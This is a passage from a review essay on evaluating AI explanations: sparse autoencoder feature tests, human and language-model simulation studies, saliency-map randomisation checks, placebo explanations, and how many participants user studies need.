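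Most features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 responded to at most a fifth.

Low sensitivity could just mean that the new texts were poor imitations, so annotators compared 102 texts with examples that activated a feature, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real texts that had activated it. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related.

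One author helped with the annotation, which is a weakness, although hiding the source of each text makes bias less likely. The results suggest that the problem was usually in the feature, not the imitation. This complicates every prediction test, because a participant can fully understand an explanation and still predict wrongly when the feature has gaps.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *C²R* that these gaps can arise through feature absorption. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a general feature for words that start with "s" and a specific feature for the word "short". Training favours few active features, so the general one may stay inactive on "short" if the specific one can also encode that the word starts with "s". The general feature then activates on words that start with "s", except "short". A person who sees only the words that activate it is unlikely to guess the exception.

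The problem seems to be worse in larger autoencoders. In one family that Tian and colleagues tested, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. These averages cover only fairly common features that still respond when the surrounding text is cut short. In their detailed study of one large autoencoder, only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features met these conditions, so the rest could be more or less sensitive.

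Written labels can add further errors. When the researchers gave the text-writing model an automatic description as well as the examples, its texts became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. In the test by Gu and colleagues, written descriptions also did worse than example images for every image collection and model. Someone who reads only a label such as "round shapes" may miss details that are visible in the examples.

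### Can people predict activations?

Bills and colleagues introduced the simulation test for neurons in 2023, using language models to make the predictions so that they didn't need human raters. Cunningham and colleagues then used the test to check their feature labels. For image models, researchers have often judged sparse autoencoders by technical measures, such as how well they rebuild the original activations, rather than by asking people. An exception was the 2025 study in which people compared pairs of neurons.

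Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, ran the full simulation test with people. They chose two features from a sparse autoencoder trained on bird photographs, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water. For each feature, participants saw five photographs, each divided into 16 patches marked as low, medium or high activation. They described what the feature responded to, then predicted the level for each patch in ten new photographs, five that strongly activated the feature and five random ones.

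Most people named the branches and the water correctly, but their predictions were less accurate. The average correlation with the true activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and individual scores varied widely. One person could tell low patches of water from medium ones but not medium from high. Another thought the branch feature might relate to the bird's habitat or its size.

Naming a feature is easier because a rough idea is enough. "Branches" is a good summary, but a person can't tell from it whether a thick trunk counts, or how strongly the feature activates on a patch with a twig across only one corner. Participants who gave more detailed descriptions seemed better at recognising photographs in which the feature was not active at all.

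Even these scores may overstate how well people understood the features. Twenty-one people took part, but the researchers excluded five whose explanations of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". Excluding them makes sense for comparing a language model with careful human raters, but it is a problem for measuring human understanding, because some of the five may have tried hard and failed. The two features were also among the most active and had everyday names, so many others would probably be harder to understand.

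The test took participants 25 minutes on average, because two features required 320 predictions. At that pace, one person would need about 2,560 hours to go through all 12,288 features in the autoencoder, which is why researchers want a language model to do it.

### Ratings of interpretability

Asking people how interpretable a feature seems is much quicker. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this in *FaCT* for a new kind of image classifier that uses sparse autoencoder features to make its decisions. The features' contributions add up exactly to the score for each class. Each feature's activation also splits exactly into contributions from the pixels, so the researchers can draw a saliency map for the feature without approximation.

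In the study, 38 volunteers each rated 46 sets of images from 1 to 5. Each set contained the ten images that most activated a feature. The volunteers found the new features more interpretable than the ordinary channels of a similar network, in both early and late layers.

The researchers also tested whether the maps helped by showing some volunteers a feature's images with maps and others the same images without them. Maps raised the ratings by about half a point for features in early layers, which often respond to simple patterns. Ten photographs may have nothing obvious in common until the maps mark a similar curve in each. For one such feature, the maps raised the average rating by 2.5 points.

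Some of the largest increases may be due to chance. Each volunteer belonged to one of ten groups, so only about four people rated each version of a feature. The researchers also plotted the effect of the maps for features that had scored 2.5 or less without them. Some of these features probably scored low by chance, and they would tend to score higher with a new group of raters even if the maps made no difference.

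These ratings are subjective, and a forced-choice test with the same features would show whether the maps helped people learn something they could use.

The choice of human measure also affects which automatic metrics look good. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues developed a metric for how consistent the marked regions are across a feature's images. For late-layer features, it agreed at least roughly with the ratings of all 38 volunteers. Chiaburu and colleagues found that existing metrics for sparse autoencoders did not track simulation scores from a language model. For one image model, sparse autoencoder features scored higher than the original activations on the simulation test (0.35 against 0.28) but lower on a standard metric for whether a feature stands for one thing (0.050 against 0.060). Depending on the measure, a developer could conclude that the autoencoder had made the model easier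 or harder to interpret.

### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of features, but researchers need to know whether people would give similar ratings. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to test features of a language model. GPT-5-mini wrote an explanation of each feature from 15 extracts, and a separate run used the explanation to predict which of 15 new extracts would activate the feature. Three human annotators did both steps for 30 features, making 450 predictions each. On average, they agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of the predictions, but the correlation between the human and model scores was only 0.74.

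High agreement can be misleading when most items have the same answer. Suppose a feature is active in only three of 100 texts. A person finds all three, while a model labels every text "inactive". They agree on 97% of the texts, although the model never detected the feature.

This probably doesn't explain the figure of 97.3%. In an example that the paper prints, for a feature that responds to round shapes, five of the 15 new extracts describe something round. If that is typical, a rater who always answered "inactive" would be right 67% of the time. Two raters who each picked a third of the extracts at random would agree on

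$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 56\%$$

of them. The annotators and GPT-5-mini agreed far more often than that, although one example is a thin basis for estimating the usual share of active extracts.

A more likely reason for the lower correlation is that it compares scores for whole features instead of single answers. A feature's score is the share of its 15 extracts for which the prediction was right, so one different answer changes it by almost 7 percentage points. Most of the autoencoders in the paper averaged about 92%, which leaves little room for features to differ. An annotator disagreed with GPT-5-mini on only about 12 of 450 answers, but even a few disagreements can reorder features with such close scores. GPT-5-mini may match people's individual answers well but be less reliable for judging which features people would understand best.

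The annotators and GPT-5-mini could also agree and both be wrong. If the 30 features were typical, GPT-5-mini would have been wrong about 36 times in 450. Each annotator disagreed with it only about 12 times, so the two would have shared at least 24 wrong answers. Gaps in the features could cause these shared mistakes, because GPT-5-mini and the annotator would both predict a response that didn't occur.

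Small differences between methods therefore deserve caution. Jin and colleagues' new training method scored 92.4%, compared with 92.1% for the standard method it builds on. With 128 features and 15 predictions for each, that gap is about six predictions out of 1,920. They conclude only that their method did not noticeably change interpretability. They repeated the ratings with the larger GPT-5 and got similar scores, but two models from the same company could share weaknesses.

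Automated ratings can also be too low. Tian and colleagues looked at features with high sensitivity but low automated scores, and most seemed interpretable to them. They attribute the low scores to noise in the automated test.

### Language models as study participants

A language model can stand in for participants in a study of what people would learn from an explanation only if it rates features well and also makes mistakes where people do.

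The results from Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that developers who use a language model's scores to estimate human performance can overestimate how well people predict features. Google's language model Gemma did better than the average participant on both features, with correlations of 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water. Gemma was not shown the photographs, only short captions that another model had written for each patch.

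Gemma tended to do well or badly on the same images as people did. Across 14 images, its scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. The researchers left out six other images in which the feature was inactive everywhere, because a correlation is undefined when all the true values are the same. Gemma correctly predicted no activation for four of these images, and seven of the 16 participants did so for all or nearly all six.

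A model's low scores are also hard to interpret. When Gemma does badly, the feature may be difficult for anyone to understand, or the caption may have left out a visual detail that a person looking at the photograph might see at once. Another model might also write a better explanation.

The same caution applies to the forced-choice test by Gu and colleagues. GPT-5.6-Terra did better with weak examples and edited images, so these contain useful information about the features. People might gain more from them, because a change in a bird's tail is easy to see, or less, because comparing so many pictures is tiring. Researchers could test whether the model is a good substitute for people by giving people the same pairs of images and checking whether they and the model get the same ones wrong.

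## What can a user study establish about an explanation's quality?

A user study can show that a particular group of people did a particular task better with an explanation than without it. The improvement doesn't by itself show that the explanation is faithful, because people sometimes benefit from a display that has little to do with the model. The result also depends on what the researchers compare the explanation with, and small studies may detect only very large effects.

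Random assignment lets researchers test whether an explanation affects how well people do a task. The groups should differ only by chance and in whether they saw the explanation, and researchers can calculate how large a gap chance would plausibly produce. The result may not carry over to other tasks. *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) asked people to judge either loan applicants or criminal defendants, with about 30 people for each display. For loans, people who saw the model's prediction were right 62.4% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who also saw SHAP scores. For defendants, the figures were 54.5% and 57.0%.

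Even the loan result is less certain than it looks. People shown LIME scores for the same model, also as a bar chart, were right only 60.2% of the time. With 30 people per group, some of this gap could be due to chance differences between the people in each group. The paper's standard errors of about 2 percentage points are what 600 independent decisions would give. But each person made 20 decisions, and someone who is good at one is probably good at the others, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

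### When a random map does as well as a real one

The face experiment that Müller's review mentions is the clearest evidence that how well people perform with an explanation doesn't show whether it is faithful to the model. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) had 1,058 online workers guess people's ages from photographs. Most groups also saw a model's guess, and some saw a saliency map too. The map was either the real one from the model that made the guess, one from a different model that had learned to use the brightness of the background, or a random pattern placed near the edge of the picture.

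| What people saw | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Model's guess and its real map | 8.0 |
| Model's guess and the other model's map | 8.5 |
| Model's guess and a random map | 8.7 |
| Model's guess, presented as coming from an assistant called Pat | 8.0 |

None of the maps significantly changed people's accuracy compared with showing them only the model's guess. The false maps didn't significantly reduce trust either, measured by how close people's answers were to the model's. When asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable, people rated the real maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. These results alone are not enough to reliably identify which map came from the model.

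Some AI-focused tasks provide indirect evidence of faithfulness. In the husky experiment by Colin and colleagues, real maps helped people but maps made without the classifier did not, so the real ones must have contained some information about the classifier. This is evidence only about the classifiers and images in the experiment, and maps that are informative on average can still be wrong in particular cases.

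*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same reasoning to explanations that language models write about their own answers. Other language models used these explanations to predict what the first model would do. The explanations helped overall, but about 7% of those from the most advanced models led every predictor to the wrong answer, compared with about 15% for two small models.

### Randomisation tests

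A more direct way to check whether a map depends on a model is to damage the model and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the network had learned was left. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

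Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Such a map can look convincing to people, and might even help them see an object, while revealing nothing about what the network learned.

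Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several of the network's layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the class might now count against it. The outline survives partly because, with a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

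Later researchers accepted that a map should depend on the model but disputed whether these tests measure that. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021), the objection is that the original images were too simple. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, both a trained and an untrained network may respond to the digit, and a perfectly good method would then produce similar maps for both. They argue that a fair test should average over different tasks for which the same image could serve:

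$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for an untrained network. If $\Lambda(x)$ is far from zero, the method is sensitive to what the network has learned.

To create tasks with a known answer, researchers placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the objects from one group. The correct map should mark the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided backpropagation's maps did this for the trained network but marked both objects for an untrained one, so the method can depend on the model. However, someone looking at a map of an ordinary photograph of one bird can't assume that it does, because the map might look the same if the network had learned nothing.

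Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different flaw, which is that a useless map can pass. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method just draws random dots, the maps before and after randomisation are unrelated, so $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero and the similarity is very low. By this measure, the random dots do extremely well. Noisy methods such as plain gradients get some of the same undeserved credit.

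Binder and colleagues point out that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only a network's upper layers are randomized. Suppose the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake. The upper layers then receive no information about it, so the lake can't affect the output whatever their weights are, and a faithful map leaves it blank before and after randomization. This argument is weaker when every layer is randomized, and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even then. But when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images and measured how the network's output changed, guided backpropagation predicted the changes much better than plain gradients did. A developer could therefore reject or choose guided backpropagation depending on the test.

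Researchers still use randomisation tests, often with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among others, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised. The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map scored 0.963 out of 1 for similarity after randomisation, suggesting it barely changed, but the most important tenth of its regions overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

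Failing a randomisation test is therefore a good reason to investigate a method, but passing is weak evidence that its maps are right. Many methods lack even this evidence. A table of published results in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) has no entry for LIME or for two common versions of SHAP, although the survey by Ma and colleagues found that user studies tested SHAP and LIME most often.

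### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers reply that an explanation only has to be useful. Davis and colleagues argue that explanations have no intrinsic value and that there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with. They liken an explanation to a chart, which designers judge by what people can do with it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a narrower argument about single decisions that a person can check. If an AI answers that a maze has an exit and draws a valid path to it, the path proves the answer, even if the AI reached that answer in some other way.

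This reply works for the maze because the person can see that the path is valid. A saliency map rarely provides that kind of proof. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from a label that one hospital prints on the X-rays of its sickest patients. The saliency method behaves like an edge detector and outlines cloudy patches in the lungs. In a trial, doctors who see the map look at these patches more carefully, and their accuracy rises from 80% to 85%.

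The trial's result is valid, and a hospital that only wanted better diagnoses would have reason to use the display. But the doctors may conclude that the model examines the lungs. If the hospital then changes its labels, the model's predictions become unreliable but the maps look the same, so the doctors have no warning. An engineer who used the same maps to check the model would have missed the fault even before the labels changed.

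An edge detector alone would produce the benefit in this example, so the benefit also has nothing to do with explaining the model. The same may be true of the gain from heatmaps in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

Usefulness can therefore be enough for a display that helps someone find a tumour, provided that researchers keep checking the results. But finding a model's faults, auditing it or challenging its decision requires true information about the model. Fok and Weld suggest that explanations may be better suited to debugging and audits than to individual decisions, and debugging and audits are where faithfulness matters most.

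A faithful explanation isn't enough either, because people can still misread it. Xuan and colleagues found misreadings even though they explained only simple models whose workings are fully visible, such as decision trees, so unfaithful explanations can't have been the cause. A developer needs evidence both that an explanation is right about the model and that people understand it correctly.

### How the comparison decides the result

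The face experiment shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. People with the real map were 2 years more accurate than people with only the photograph. They were only 0.4 years more accurate than people who saw the model's guess, a difference that could be due to chance, and no more accurate than people who got the guess from "Pat".

Müller sorted the comparisons in her review from weak to strong. Each one supports a different conclusion.

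| Comparison | What it would mean if people did better with the map | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | The display contains some usable information | People usually did better with maps, but in no study did they do so under every condition |
| Heatmap of eye-catching areas, made without the model | The benefit depends on the model | Real maps were better for predicting a model's answers but not for classifying images |
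| Areas chosen by people | The map is a better pointer than a person | In one study, people recognised objects equally well from either; other results varied with the method and image |
| Model's confidence score | The map adds something to a single number | Adding a map sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm |
| AI alone | The person with the map adds something to the AI | People with maps were usually no better |

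In the few studies where people with saliency maps beat the AI alone, Müller found similar gains among people who had no map or a deliberately uninformative one. The gain may therefore have come from combining a person's judgement with the AI's, which doesn't require an explanation.

### Placebo explanations

Even when a study includes a control group that sees no explanations, it may not show that an explanation's content made the difference, because people may respond to receiving any explanation at all. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request when it came with a reason, even an empty one. It also reports a proposal to use such "placebic" explanations as the baseline in user studies. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that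 this matters especially for satisfaction, which almost any explanation will raise unless it is obviously false.

Comparing a real explanation with a placebo can show that the real one works. In an earlier experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people learning to solve chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after useful explanations than after placebos. The comparison can also show that an explanation only feels helpful. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large a model's errors were. Everyone saw the data and SHAP scores, and some also read a summary by a language model. The placebo was a summary written for a different case.

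Participants were right 47.9% of the time with the real summary, 45.8% with the placebo and 45.0% with neither. Real summaries significantly increased confidence, and the increase from placebos just missed significance. Real summaries multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 1.24, but the plausible range runs from 0.68 to 2.28, so they could substantially improve or substantially reduce accuracy.

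Random explanations can make people rely on a model more, but they can also reduce trust in it. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trying to spot deceptive texts followed the model's predictions more often when random words were highlighted, though real highlights had a larger effect. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), random explanations reduced people's reported trust in a moderately accurate classifier, while faithful ones did not significantly reduce it. People may have noticed that the random explanations made no sense. A placebo explanation has to look plausible, because otherwise the study will only show that people trust a model less when its explanations are nonsense.

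A good placebo for a saliency map would be the map that the same method produces for a network with random weights, adjusted to mark as much of the image as the real map does. If people did just as well with the placebo, the real map's benefit could not come from anything the network had learned. Guided backpropagation would often produce nearly the same picture for both.

### How many people a study needs

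Suppose that an explanation improves people's scores by 0.4 standard deviations. If scores typically vary by 17 percentage points from person to person, this is an improvement of about 7 points. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the improvement is real. With the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each of two groups is approximately

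$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.4^2} \approx 98$$

where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the desired power. A study therefore needs about 100 people with the explanation and 100 without it.

Showing that experts benefit more than non-experts is harder, because researchers have to estimate the benefit in each population and subtract one from the other. Four averages contribute random error instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. If the benefits differ by 0.4 standard deviations, the study needs about 200 people in each of four groups, or 400 experts and 400 non-experts. If one population gains 0.4 and the other 0.2, the difference is 0.2, and each group needs almost 800 people.

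Few studies have close to enough participants. Sayres and colleagues tested 10 ophthalmologists, Jin and colleagues 35 neurosurgeons, and Rainey and colleagues 40 qualified radiographers. The 12 experts and 11 novices in Naqvi and colleagues' study differed by 6.7 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. A study of that size has roughly a 15% chance of detecting a difference that large. Even the 223 doctors in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, if divided evenly into four groups, would be enough to detect a difference in benefit only if it were about 0.75 standard deviations or larger.

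A small study that finds no significant difference between groups may still be compatible with a large benefit from the explanation, and a confidence interval would show this. Davis and colleagues write that a study falsifies the claim that an explanation is useful if the groups don't differ significantly, which is too strong for samples like these.

Asking each person more questions helps, but less than recruiting more people. Chu and colleagues calculated that they needed 546 guesses per group to detect a difference of one year, and they collected about 828, ten from each person. This calculation treats every guess as independent. If the correlation between the errors of one person is 0.1, those guesses are worth only about

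$$\frac{828}{1 + 9 \times 0.1} \approx 436$$

independent ones, fewer than the target. Their analysis did allow for differences between people, but the study was probably less sensitive than planned.

Testing the same people with and without the explanation reduces the number of participants needed even further. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison between experts and non-experts needs about 100 of each instead of 400. This works well when people judge separate photographs but badly when they look for a fault, because someone who finds it with one display will remember it when they try the next.

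### Participants who use AI

Large samples are only useful if the participants are who they seem to be and do the task themselves. Naqvi and colleagues first advertised their study on LinkedIn and on machine-learning forums on Reddit, and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI literacy. When they interviewed people from this group, they found that most knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study, so they discarded the entire round.

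The researchers then recruited through university newsletters, professional groups and people they trusted. Of the 290 responses, 108 qualified, and 23 people completed the study. Participants also had to keep their cameras on and describe their experience before starting. The drawback of these recruitment precautions is that people who know one another through universities and professional networks tend to be alike. All 23 participants were between 21 and 30.

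The researchers found the problem because they talked to each person. An online experiment with multiple-choice questions might never have revealed it. If a chatbot answers for 30% of the people in every group, and the explanation makes no difference to its answers, a true benefit of 0.4 standard deviations shrinks to 0.28. The study then needs about 200 people per group instead of 100 to detect the benefit. The study could also overestimate how much an explanation helps people, because a chatbot may make good use of a long written explanation that a person would have skipped.

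False experts also distort comparisons between groups. If half of the "experts" are novices who passed the entry test with a chatbot, experts and novices will look more alike than they are. Supervised sessions and questions about a person's actual work are slow, but they protect the comparison better than an online test score.

### A test of simplicity and depth

No study described so far has varied expertise, detail and time together and measured both preference and performance. An experiment could do this with classifiers of bird photographs. The non-experts would be people who have never trained a model, and the experts engineers who regularly work on image classifiers. Neither group should know much about birds, so that they differ only in their knowledge of AI.

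The study would randomly assign people within each population to one of three groups. The first would see the photographs and the classifier's predictions. The second would also see a single saliency map for each photograph. The third would see the same map plus separate maps for internal features, example images for each feature, and a search tool for other photographs that activate a given feature. Because the second and third groups would see the same saliency map, any difference between them would come from the added detail. Adding a fourth group with placebo maps would show whether any benefit of the single map came from the classifier.

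Everyone would do a short and a long task with different classifiers:

- In the short task, people have ten seconds to accept or reject each label. The researchers score correct and incorrect labels separately, since a display that makes people accept everything would look helpful if most labels were right.
- In the long task, people have 45 minutes to decide whether a classifier is fit for use and to describe any fault. Some classifiers have a planted fault, such as recognising a duck by the water around it, and others are sound. Participants don't know which is which, and they lose points for reporting faults that aren't there.

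Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should check that each display contains evidence of the planted faults. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether participants who missed a fault had overlooked the evidence or never been shown it. At the end, participants would try both displays on a new classifier and say which they preferred before learning their scores.

The design could separate several accounts of why people want different amounts of detail.

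| If this is right | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise determines what helps | Non-experts do better with the simple display, experts with the detailed one | The same |
| Time determines what helps | Both do better with the simple display | Both do better with the detailed one |
| Expertise affects only taste | Experts and non-experts prefer different displays but do equally well with both | The same |

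The main difficulty is recruiting enough experts. With 200 people per group, the three basic groups would require 600 engineers, and the placebo group another 200. Several laboratories could share one protocol and combine their results, or researchers could look only for a large difference. If the extra benefit of detail for experts were 0.8 standard deviations, about 50 people per group would be enough, or 150 engineers without the placebo group. The short task could use even fewer people, because each person could judge different photographs with each display.
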